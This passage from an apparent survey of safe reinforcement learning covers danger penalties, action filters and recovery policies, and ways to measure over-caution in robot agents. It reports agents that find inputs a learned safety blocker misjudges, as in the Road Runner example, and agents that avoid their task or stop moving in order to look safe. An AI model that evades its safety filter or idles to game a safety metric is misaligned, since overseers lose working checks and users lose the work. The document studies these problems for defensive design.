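Thomas and colleagues built this penalty into an algorithm called SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation). It learns several models of how the robot moves and uses them to simulate ten steps ahead from recorded states. The designer supplies a check that recognises unsafe states, both real and simulated, so the agent can learn from simulated falls. SMBPO sets C with the formula above, using the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.

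They tested SMBPO on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a running "cheetah" whose head must not touch the ground, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. They removed the usual bonus for staying upright so that the task reward would not encourage safety by itself. Averaged over five runs, SMBPO earned about as much reward as several earlier safety methods, or more, with a fraction of their violations. Those methods included SQRL, Recovery RL and RCPO, which subtracts a safety critic's estimate from the reward.

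These competing algorithms learned only from real steps, so some of SMBPO's advantage probably came from its simulated data. SMBPO with C set to zero is a fairer comparison. It learned about as efficiently but had more violations, so the penalty does seem to help. Setting C by hand to larger values cut violations substantially, but the reward rose more slowly.

The experiments do not fully match the theory. The true gap before a fall is unknown for these robots, so ten steps may be too few. The proof also relies on the most pessimistic of the models' predictions, but Thomas and colleagues used the average because the pessimistic version seemed to hold back exploration.

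### Larger penalties in theory

In principle, a larger penalty than necessary does no harm. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a deterministic system there is always a finite penalty above which the best policy avoids failure wherever possible and collects as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further lowers the value of unsafe states but not of safe ones, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty.

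In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot receives −1 per unit of time on a shelf, 0 once it reaches the far end and +1 while it falls. With their settings, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one unit of time, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five. They conclude that when one unsafe state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. A danger model lets the designer do this without knowing in advance where the point of no return is.

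The penalty needed also depends on the task rewards. In a simulated satellite that could crash or drift out of radio range, any positive penalty was enough when the agent received reward only for reaching its target orbit. When the agent received reward for being near the right height, even at a speed that made failure unavoidable, the penalty had to reach 111. When the designer instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty had to reach 136. A designer may therefore be able to fix an unsafe reward by removing such incentives instead of raising λ.

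The result does not extend to tasks that allow some risk. In another example from the paper, an agent can stay safe for no reward or take a reward of 1 and then fail, and the designer will accept failure in 10 per cent of cases. The best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure is equally good, so no penalty singles out the 10 per cent policy. A Lagrangian method can therefore find the right penalty and still produce a policy that is far too risky or too cautious.

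Agents trained to keep some randomness in their actions, such as SAC agents, may never be perfectly safe. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough finite penalty can bring their risk below any chosen level above zero, but not that it can eliminate the risk.

### The smallest safe penalty when outcomes are uncertain

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for the smallest penalty that makes an agent minimise its chance of a catastrophe when that chance can't always be zero. They study tasks without discounting in which every episode ends either safely or in a catastrophe. The size of their penalty is

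(r_max − r_min) × D / K

or −r_min if that is larger. D, the *diameter*, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, from any state and under any policy that is sure to end it. K, the *controllability* (which they write as C), is the smallest difference that a change of policy can make to the chance of ending safely, counting only policies that differ in this respect.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 unit of reward per step and a trip lasts at most 50 steps on average, so taking a risk can save it at most 50 units. If the risky route adds 5 percentage points to its chance of falling, the penalty has to be 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 to cancel out that saving. If the risky route always led to a fall, a penalty of 50 would be enough.

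Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, whatever the rewards. The claim seems too strong, because a task that already gives a high reward for a safe ending may need hardly any penalty. In their four-state example, a smaller penalty that ignored D still produced safe policies in some conditions. Their formula is better read as giving a penalty that is always sufficient.

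D and K are hard to measure, so the practical version of the method sets the penalty using the gap between the lowest and highest values the agent has estimated so far. This leaves out K, but accidents lower the estimated values, which raises the penalty. In a grid world with a lava pit, the learned penalty grew as the agent's moves became more random. In a harder simulated task, a robot had to reach goals without hitting obstacles, and each collision ended the episode. The learned penalty led to a much lower failure rate than an ordinary learner and two constrained methods, but also a lower reward. The method treats all catastrophes as equally bad and applies only to those that end an episode.

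### Why very large penalties hurt learning

The theorems apply to an agent that has already found the best policy. Massiani and colleagues warn that while an agent is still learning, a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. In the lava world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 and found that small ones gave unsafe policies, while large ones slowed learning.

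Part of the problem is that most methods train the network by minimising the squared error of its value estimates. If a fall carries a penalty of 10,000 and the network predicted none, that one record contributes as much error as 100 million ordinary records that are each wrong by 1. Fitting it can disturb the small differences in value that the robot uses to pick the route that delivers more parcels. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety with a neural network, because in a network the value estimates for safe and unsafe states affect each other.

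Exploration increases the expected penalty. If the robot sometimes picks a random action, and this makes it fall on 1 in 100 visits to the approach, a penalty of 10,000 lowers its reward by an average of 100 per visit. An algorithm that learns the value of what the robot actually does, including the random actions, will then avoid the approach, even though the robot could use it safely without them. A large λ also magnifies errors in the danger score. When λ is 10,000, a score that is 0.001 too high lowers the reward by an extra 10 per step. The robot may then stay away and never collect the evidence that would correct the score.

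The best weight also varies from task to task. Thomas and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for the methods they compared with SMBPO. For RCPO, the best weight was 10 on three robots and 1 on the ant. For a Lagrangian method, it was 1,000 on the hopper and the cheetah but 1 on the ant and the humanoid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) penalised agents for proposing actions that a safeguard had to correct. Learning was stable for a simulated quadrotor only with high weights, but a low weight worked best in a navigation task where an obstacle always lay between the agent and its goal.

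A more informative penalty can work better than a larger one. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) sampled states similar to the one where a collision occurred and set the penalty to how often the policy would repeat the action that caused it. In simulated robot navigation, this drastically reduced unsafe behaviour compared with penalising collisions alone, and the robots still performed their task well. The method needs a designer who can specify which states are similar enough to be dangerous.

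When a designer can adjust only the size of the penalty, Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient penalty. The designer can estimate it from the range of rewards and the slowest recorded failures, then raise the penalty in stages if the trained agent still takes risks.

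## Blocking risky actions and handing control to a recovery policy

Unlike a danger penalty, an action filter can protect an agent starting with the first step of training. But the designer has to supply a threshold for unacceptable danger and a safer alternative.

### A blocker trained on human decisions

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one of the researchers watched an agent learn an Atari game, slowed down so that a human could keep up, and blocked every action that was about to cause a catastrophe. After about 4.5 hours, the team trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions from the recorded frames. The Blocker then replaced the human for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

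A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so the researchers chose a threshold that would miss as few catastrophes as possible. They start with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raise it until the agent can learn the game. In Pong, the Blocker replaced every blocked action with "up". Their other technique was to make the agent choose again, while always allowing the action the Blocker rated least dangerous so the agent always had an action available.

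In Pong and in Space Invaders, where the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still played well. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

Road Runner, in which the player is a bird chased by a coyote, was harder. Losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, and the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Agents can benefit from dying in this game because a well-timed death lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. An early version of the Blocker worked for 16 million frames, until the agent learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, which probably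 looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths by a factor of 20.

A filter's average error rate can be misleading when the agent gains reward from the catastrophe. Through trial and error, the agent will tend to find inputs that the filter gets wrong, and the reward will then make it return to them.

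The human time needed is the time to judge one frame, multiplied by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The total was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing the agent would take at least a year.

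They also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so neither the human nor the Blocker had to recognise danger well in advance.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition under which a filter never blocks the best action. The condition holds if the designer can estimate every action's value to within β and the filter blocks only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action then passes even if its estimate is β too low and another action's is β too high. Any action that passes is at most 4β worse than the best one. If β is 5 and a fall reduces value by 100, the filter always blocks an action that makes an otherwise avoidable fall certain. It may still allow an action that adds a 15 per cent risk of falling, because that action is only 15 units worse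 and the limit is 20.

### How Recovery RL works

Human oversight is expensive, and a fixed replacement such as "up" rarely suffices outside simple games. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, replace the human's labels with recorded accidents and the fixed action with a learned recovery policy. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect violations.** The designer records a set of steps that includes violations, such as collisions. These records don't have to show the task being done well.
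2. **Pre-train.** A safety critic learns from the records with the same Bellman equation as in SQRL. The recovery policy learns to choose actions to which the critic gives a low danger.
3. **Define the recovery set.** This contains every combination of state and action whose estimated danger exceeds the risk threshold ε.
4. **Switch.** At each step the task policy, which learns only from the task reward, proposes an action. If the proposal falls in the recovery set, the recovery policy acts instead.
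5. **Relabel and update.** All three components continue to learn, but the task policy's records list the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy did something else.

The last step matters because the task policy needs to learn from its own proposals. Suppose the delivery robot's task policy proposes driving on towards the ledge, but the recovery policy reverses instead, and the robot ends up back in the middle of the platform with no reward. Recording the action as "reversed" teaches the task policy about reversing but not about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing to drive on. Recording it as "drove on" teaches the task policy that this proposal earns no reward. The critic and the recovery policy still need the action the robot actually took, so they use separate records.

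Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free version is a network that directly outputs the action with the lowest estimated danger. The model-based version learns how the robot moves, simulates 5 to 15 steps ahead and picks the plan with the lowest total danger. With the discounts and thresholds they chose, recovery begins two to eight steps before a violation that would otherwise be certain.

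### Results in simulation and on a surgical robot

The six simulated tasks were two navigation problems with obstacles, a maze, a second maze seen only through camera images, and two tasks in which a gripper had to lift a red block without toplling its neighbours, the last of which added a moving arm as an obstacle. In the physical test, a da Vinci surgical robot guided by camera images had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching plastic obstacles.

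Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

counted over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best earlier method in simulation and 3 times as high on the physical robot. The simulated comparison is the stronger one, with five earlier methods and ten runs of each. Every method with a safety critic received the same recorded violations, so the difference lies in how each method used its critic. On the physical robot, the only competitors were a Lagrangian method and an agent that ignored safety, with three runs of each.

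The ratio suits accidents that are harmful but tolerable. An agent with 999 successes and nine violations scores 100, and so does an agent with 99 successes and no violations. Someone who cannot tolerate any violations would strongly prefer the second agent. In separate counts of successes and violations, Recovery RL was among the safest methods on every task, usually with about as many successes as the best alternative.

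In the block-lifting task without the moving arm, removing pre-training made performance much worse, while switching off later updates to the critic and recovery policy did less harm. Without relabelling, the agent rarely succeeded. It still did well when the recorded data was cut from 20,000 steps to 1,000, but not with fewer. Of the 20,000 steps, 363 contained violations, so if the smaller set had the same proportion, about 18 violations were enough.

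The model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one on the two block tasks. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning ahead makes up for errors in the critic.

### When there is no way back

These results depend on someone being able to cause violations on purpose beforehand. For the navigation tasks, the designers placed the agent at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. On the surgical robot, 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. Causing violations this way is acceptable with plastic obstacles but not with a patient. Where nobody can stage the real catastrophe, the records have to come from a simulator or a milder version of the event, and the critic may then fail to detect the real catastrophe.

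The method also assumes that the agent can get back to safety. In the first maze and the block task without the moving arm, the recovery policy was already in control in 83 to 98 per cent of violations. Either the warning came too late or the policy chose poor actions, and the figures don't show how often each happened. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the agent could call a human instead, but a few steps of warning may not give a human time to act. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was never in control when a violation happened, so the critic had failed to detect the danger.

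A fixed threshold also makes little sense when no action can reduce the danger. If the delivery robot is sliding on oil, every action might have a danger of 0.56, and blocking them all achieves nothing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) therefore compare the proposed action with a backup policy's action, and intervene only if the proposal is more dangerous by some margin η. On the oil the difference is zero, so the agent keeps control. Just before the oil, driving on has a danger of 0.39 and turning back might have 0.01, so the backup takes over.

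### FAITH: learning the task behind a filter

Keeping control on the oil is harmless if every outcome is equally bad, but if some are worse than others, the agent should still choose the least harmful one. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) handles both cases with a single filter and no separate recovery mode.

The designer supplies a harm function that is positive in unsafe states and grows with the severity of the violation. For a humanoid robot near a person, it measures how far any part of the robot reaches into a protected area. Like the hazard critics in FOCAL, the critic predicts the worst harm that will follow an action, and a prediction of zero or below counts as safe. The prediction assumes that the robot behaves as safely as it can after that action, so, unlike in SQRL or Recovery RL, the correct prediction does not change as the task policy learns.

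A second network, the filter, takes the proposed action and outputs a corrected one. It trains by minimising

(size of the correction)² + λ · max(0, predicted harm + δ)

where δ is a safety margin. If the proposal is safe, making no correction gives the lowest possible value, zero. If the proposal is unsafe but a safe action exists, a large λ favours the smallest correction that makes it safe. If no action is safe, the second term dominates and the filter moves towards the least harmful action. With one-dimensional actions between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, a filter that minimised this expression exactly would come within 0.04 of the lowest predicted harm.

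In FAITH, the task policy trains only on the ordinary reward, while the filter learns safety and stays in place throughout training. Zhang and colleagues argue that a penalty gives a single policy conflicting goals whenever the rewarding action differs from the safe one.

They tested a simulated humanoid on 4,096 episodes of two tasks. In one it walked at a given speed near protected areas, and in the other it also received a push at the start. A hand-designed filter based on a simplified model of the robot's movement served as a comparison, and the table uses its safest setting for each task:

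| | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe episodes | Pushed: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.4% | 2,428 | 21.5% | 123 |
| Hand-designed filter | 99.95% | 2,182 | 84.5% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.5% | 80 |

When walking, the robot kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward with only two violations. FAITH did less well with pushes. It was one percentage point safer than the hand-designed filter, a difference that could be chance, and earned 31 per cent less reward. This was partly because the robot learned to fall away from the protected area, which did not count as unsafe, when it could not both keep its balance and stay clear.

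On a simpler task, driving a car in a circle, FAITH was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that had no violations. When they trained the task policy without the filter and added the filter afterwards, the reward fell from 19.2 to 9.0. A policy trained this way keeps proposing actions that the filter changes, and it has not learned to adapt to those changes.

FAITH still requires a designer to choose the weight λ, which is now in the filter instead of the task policy. In a simple test with a single moving point, cutting the maximum λ to a quarter of its usual value led to violations from almost every starting state, including those from which the point could have stayed safe. Doubling the maximum made little difference. The weight is easier to choose here than in a danger penalty, because a designer can set it high without making the task reward harder to learn from. Zhang and colleagues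 give no guarantee for the learned filter, and they report no safety statistics for their demonstrations on a physical humanoid.

### Choosing between a filter and a penalty

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best theoretical argument for using a filter alone. It defines a perfect filter as one that blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state from which safety is no longer certain. An agent that trains and operates behind such a filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so a safe policy keeps all its reward. It also turns any unsafe policy into a safe one, which cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

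However, "safe" here means guaranteed safe, the strict standard that Hans and colleagues used, so no perfect filter exists where every action carries some risk. Learned filters also make mistakes. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a simulated car, a filter that relied on a learned safety estimate had fewer violations than the unfiltered methods but did not eliminate them. A second filter had no violations. It simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback policy and checked that the car could still stop. This check requires a simulator and a state known to be safe.

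A filter without a penalty therefore makes sense when it can stay in place permanently, a safe alternative is nearly always available, and the danger estimate is reliable. The agent should train with the same filter it will have in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this critical because the policy then learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

A penalty makes more sense when nothing can intervene in time, or when the finished agent has to run without a filter and failures during training do little harm. A penalty also discourages risks too small to trigger a filter. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a filter allows both an action with a 0.9 per cent chance of a fall and one with a 0.01 per cent chance. If the robot takes the larger risk once on each of 100 deliveries, it has about a 60 per cent chance of falling at least once, compared with 1 per cent for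 the smaller risk.

Using both a filter and a penalty is sensible when the filter may miss some dangers or may not always be available. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested both on a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter used a model of the drone instead of a learned critic. The penalty was proportional to the square of the filter's correction, so the drone lost reward only when the filter changed its proposed action. They also started every training episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. With this setup, the drone broke the safety limits on about 0.2 per cent of training steps, compared with 67 to 83 per cent without the filter.

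### What happens when the filter comes off

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then removed the filter from the trained drones. The highest possible reward was 250:

| Weight of the correction penalty | Reward with filter | Reward after removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Drones trained with a small penalty depended on the filter's corrections and could barely fly without them. With a penalty weight of 10, they flew as well on average without the filter as with it. Larger penalties also reduced safety violations, but every drone flown without a filter still broke the safety limits, so an unchanged reward does not show that a filter has become unnecessary. A weight of 1 gave the best reward with the filter but was a poor choice for a drone that would later lose it.

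Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, for removal. From the agent's point of view, every intervention ends the episode with a penalty of 1, so the agent also loses all the reward it could have earned later. They prove that if the danger estimates are accurate or err on the high side, the trained policy's chance of failure without the filter is at most

the backup policy's chance of failure + η / (1 − γ) + the reward shortfall

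where the shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best possible total reward in training. With γ = 0.99, a margin η of only 0.001 adds 10 percentage points to the bound. Total reward in this setting can reach 100, so a policy that falls short by 1 unit, or 1 per cent of that maximum, already makes the bound useless. A more general version divides the shortfall by the size of the penalty. Raising the penalty to 100 would cut that term to 0.01 if the agent could still train to within 1 unit of the best, while roughly doubling the bound on lost reward.

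Agents trained with a filter can sometimes behave safely after it is removed. *CBF-RL* (2025) combined a filter in training with a safety term in the reward, and a physical humanoid then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. But in Pong, the agents trained by Saunders and colleagues kept attempting catastrophic actions as they continued to learn, even though these actions had been both blocked and penalized.

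While the filter is still on, a designer can estimate the risk of removing it. Until the first override in an episode, a filtered agent behaves exactly as it would without the filter. The share of episodes with at least one override is therefore an upper limit on the extra risk from removing the filter, as long as the policy no longer changes and the conditions stay the same. If no overrides have occurred, the 3/n rule gives this limit, as it does for a record without falls. A filter that almost never intervenes has little downside except the computation it uses, so it is usually better to leave it on when a catastrophe would be irreversible.

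## When danger is overestimated and the agent stops doing its task

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer over a bridge, which is worth 1.0, or by a detour, which is worth 0.6 because it takes longer. The bridge is safe, but after an early fall nearby the danger model scores it at 0.3. If the penalty weight λ is 2, the bridge is worth 1.0 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the robot takes the detour. Because it then gathers no new evidence about the bridge, the score stays at 0.3 and the robot never crosses again.

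This false alarm is hard to correct because any score above 0.2 keeps the robot off the bridge, so it doesn't gather evidence that crossing is safe. If the bridge were dangerous and the model scored it at 0.05, the robot would cross and eventually fall, which would correct the score. With a danger penalty, random exploration may still take the robot across occasionally, but an action filter blocks those attempts too.

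Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyses the general pattern, known as the hot stove effect. In one example, a learner samples an option whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. It tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is not. The final estimates average −0.14, and 59 per cent of learners end with a negative estimate. The bias arises because a low early average gets fewer further trials to correct it. An average of −1 after two trials rises only to about −0.67 on average after the third, whereas an average of +1 falls to about 0.17 after ten more.

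Denrell proves that this downward bias in the average holds for any distribution of payoffs, as long as better early results lead to more trials. His related result, that *most* learners underestimate the option's value, requires symmetric payoffs, and payoffs that include rare catastrophes are not symmetric. If a bridge fails once in 1,000 crossings, 99 per cent of robots that have crossed ten times have seen no failure, and they will tend to underestimate the danger. Bad luck at a rare hazard therefore makes only a few robots too cautious, so widespread over-caution must have another cause.

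### Where the overestimates come from

One cause is that an untrained agent fails often, and those early failures can affect everything it learns afterwards. Mani and colleagues showed this in a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into water. A standard Q-learner with a neural network gave low values to every cell, including those away from the water. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until it reached the 100-step limit. When the researchers added each cell's distance from the water to the agent's input, the same kind of learner explored more of the island and found a good policy.

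Designers also make critics overestimate danger on purpose, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did with their conservative critic. Mani and colleagues found that in two navigation tasks this critic kept safety penalties low but worsened task performance.

Taking the worst case over an ensemble adds more bias. If four critics make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, their highest estimate is about 0.10 too high on average. With 20 critics it is about 0.19 too high, almost enough to keep the robot off a perfectly safe bridge. More data would reduce the errors, but the agent collects data only where it goes, so the overestimates last longest in the places it avoids.

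### A robot hand that stopped moving

Tightening a safety limit can make an agent more likely to stop doing its task. Mani and colleagues trained a simulated hand with 24 joints to turn a pen, counting a dropped pen as a failure. They used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the average cost within a limit at every update. Lower limits led to fewer drops but worse performance. At a limit of 0.01, or roughly one drop in 100 episodes, the hand learned not to move. It also learned nothing about the task at a limit of zero, so the researchers used 0.1 in their main experiments.

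Resetting the agent is a known way to remove the influence of early failures in ordinary reinforcement learning. When Mani and colleagues reset a Q-learner, it failed significantly more often and performed little better. A reset agent has to relearn the same dangers by failing again.

Their own remedy is to give the policy their steps-to-danger predictions as extra input. They did this with several existing algorithms, including CPO and CRPO, which alternates between raising reward and reducing cost. The table gives averages over five runs, with drops and collision costs counted over the whole of training:

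| | Pen: reward | Pen: drops | Driving: success rate | Driving: collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 | 6,667 | 9% | 2,715 |
| CPO with predictions | 7,176 | 4,797 | 47% | 1,997 |
| CRPO | 7,893 | 5,752 | 22% | 2,966 |
| CRPO with predictions | 8,800 | 4,626 | 53% | 2,889 |

With the predictions, the agents did more of the task and failed less, which suggests that the original agents were cautious in the wrong places. But the driving results varied a lot between runs, and even the best agent failed almost half the time. The predictions helped most when danger was hard to see. In a navigation task, they raised CPO's reward by about 80 per cent when the agent had laser distance readings, and more than tripled it when the agent had only camera images. Giving the policy an ordinary estimate of the probability of failure did not help, probably because CPO already learns a similar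 estimate.

The method can underestimate distant dangers. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The start of the track is already very risky, but the model would rate it as safe because the unsafe state is many steps away. The model also gets no new evidence about places the agent avoids, so it can't be relied on to correct a false alarm.

### Telling safe success from safe idleness

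An agent can score well on safety by doing nothing. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an episode as a success only if the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe area. The agent must succeed with at least a chosen probability p and, within that limit, minimise a running cost such as energy use.

On one navigation task, an existing constrained method called Sauté had an average cost of 74, compared with 133 and 236 for two other methods. Pan and colleagues explain that Sauté often keeps costs low by staying in safe but unproductive areas. Their own method, RAPCPO, had a cost of 62 and reached the target safely in 78 per cent of episodes. The comparison puts Sauté at a disadvantage, though, because they set its cost limit to the average lowest cost that RAPCPO had achieved, and an agent that can't do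 the task at that cost can meet the limit only by doing less of the task.

Sauté's strictness works well when only a few states have a safety cost, but here every step had one. A danger model that scores every state slightly too high could cause the same problem, since each step towards the goal would use up some of the agent's safety allowance.

A small value of p can be enough to keep the agent from idling. In a test with a one-legged robot, setting p to zero produced an agent that hardly moved and had almost no costs. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates with moderate costs. From 0.8 upwards, costs rose sharply and success rates hardly improved.

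Pan and colleagues also point out that discounting makes the estimated chance of success too low. With a discount of 0.99, a success that is certain but 200 steps away scores only 0.13. RAPCPO corrects for this by learning the average discount over successful episodes and dividing the estimate by it. In a small grid world, this brought the estimates much closer to the true probabilities, but the corrected estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound on the chance of success.

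### Pessimism for safety and optimism for exploration

Requiring success discourages the agent from doing nothing, but the agent still needs a safe way to learn about places it wrongly avoids. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SOOPER, which starts from a fallback policy that is safe but performs poorly. SOOPER also learns a model of the environment that estimates its own uncertainty, and uses that uncertainty in two opposite ways.

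When the agent acts, SOOPER estimates the cost still to come if the agent takes a given action and then follows the fallback policy. The estimate is pessimistic, so greater uncertainty raises it. SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost already incurred in the episode, and if the total reaches the safety budget, the fallback policy takes over. Suppose the delivery robot's budget is 0.1, it has incurred no cost so far, and its predicted cost for crossing the bridge is 0.02. If uncertainty adds 0.10, the total is 0.12 and the robot must use the fallback policy. If later data from similar parts of the platform cuts the uncertainty term to 0.05, the total falls to 0.07 and the robot may cross.

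When the agent trains inside its learned model, it instead receives a bonus for uncertainty. This leads the task policy to look for routes it could learn from, and mistakes in simulation do no harm. A simulated episode ends wherever the fallback policy would take over, and the final reward is a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. This gives the task policy an incentive to avoid triggering the fallback only when it can safely earn more.

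SOOPER can break the self-confirming loop because evidence from permitted states can show that a forbidden state is safe before the agent visits it. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the average shortfall in reward shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes a fallback policy that is safe under every initially plausible model of the environment, an environment that changes smoothly from state to state, and uncertainty estimates wide enough to include the truth. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and they can all be wrong in the same way.

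In five simulated tasks where the fallback policy came from a slightly different environment, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training. No competing method that also met the limits clearly outperformed it. Wendl and colleagues then trained a physical remote-controlled race car, which made 60 control decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repeats, the car stayed within the limit while learning and eventually earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy. The limit applies to average cost, so these results are stronger evidence about bumping into tyres than about accidents that must never happen.

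### Calibrating how much caution is needed

A designer can use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it, instead of choosing a level of pessimism by hand. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does this by capping each action's probability at β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

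Suppose the safe policy crosses the bridge on 2 per cent of trips and the new policy would cross on 80 per cent. The combined policy crosses on 9 per cent of trips when β is 1, 33 per cent when β is 5, and 80 per cent when β is 40. To estimate the risk for each β, the method reweights the safe policy's records. At β = 5, the combined policy crosses about 17 times as often as the safe policy, so each recorded crossing counts that many times. The method raises β until the estimated risk, plus an allowance for one unseen worst case, would exceed the designer's limit.

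In a test that imitated the design of biological molecules, more than 80 per cent of an uncontrolled model's proposals soon became unusable. Moderate limits on unusable proposals slightly improved the best designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. These limits still allowed more than 60 per cent of proposals to be unusable, so the result is weak evidence about limits strict enough for catastrophes. The guarantee also covers only the average over situations. And if a false alarm keeps the safe policy from ever crossing the bridge, the method has no crossings to reweight and can't correct the false alarm.

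In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the penalty weight after each loss and lower it after safe steps. They note that this method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

### Measuring over-caution

The simplest check is the completion rate among safe episodes. *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, reports 86.8 per cent of targets reached, 2.7 per cent collisions with itself and 4.8 per cent collisions with an obstacle for one arm. If each episode has at most one of these outcomes, the arm completed 94 per cent of its collision-free episodes, and 5.7 per cent of all episodes were safe but unsuccessful. A low completion rate can also come from a lack of skill, so the designer can run the same task in a simulator without the penalty or filter to see how much of the shortfall is due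 to caution.

A second measure is the share of proposed actions that the filter blocks. If 1 proposal in 10,000 is dangerous and the filter blocks 5 per cent, at most 1 block in 500 prevents a catastrophe. A low share is harder to interpret, because the filter may be accurate or the agent may have stopped proposing anything the filter would block, including useful actions. Running the filter on recorded proposals from an agent trained without it helps distinguish these cases.

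Neither measure shows whether a particular alarm was false. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026) describes the same difficulty with restaurants. Its model flagged two of six comparison restaurants that the county never closed. One of the two had a follow-up inspection soon afterwards, and its hygiene score rose from 84 to 100. The restaurant may have fixed a real problem in time, or the flag may have been a mistake. The proposed test is to act on some flags, withhold others and compare the results.

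For an agent, this means randomly sampling flagged states, letting the agent proceed where a failure would be harmless, and comparing the danger scores with the outcomes. Large overestimates show up quickly. If the bridge's score of 0.3 were right, the robot would have only a 3 per cent chance of crossing ten times without a fall. Fourteen clean crossings would show with 95 per cent confidence that the danger is below 0.2, where the robot starts to prefer the bridge.

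Such tests can also run continuously. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, study a learner that must taste or discard each apple and finds out whether it was rotten only by tasting it. They describe an earlier method that tastes a random share of the apples it would otherwise discard. If a learner with full feedback would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones, this method makes at most

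M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

mistakes on average over T apples, provided that one of the rules it considers is always right. With both limits at 4 and 10,000 apples, the bound is 404 mistakes instead of 8. The method tastes about 2 per cent of its rejects, which could mean 200 rotten apples. That may be acceptable for a spam filter, but not for a robot that breaks when it falls.

Calibration methods built for safety can miss over-caution. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses an error score that counts only overestimates of safety. This is reasonable for limiting missed dangers, but a model that rated every state as extremely unsafe would have zero error.

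### When a failure cannot be undone

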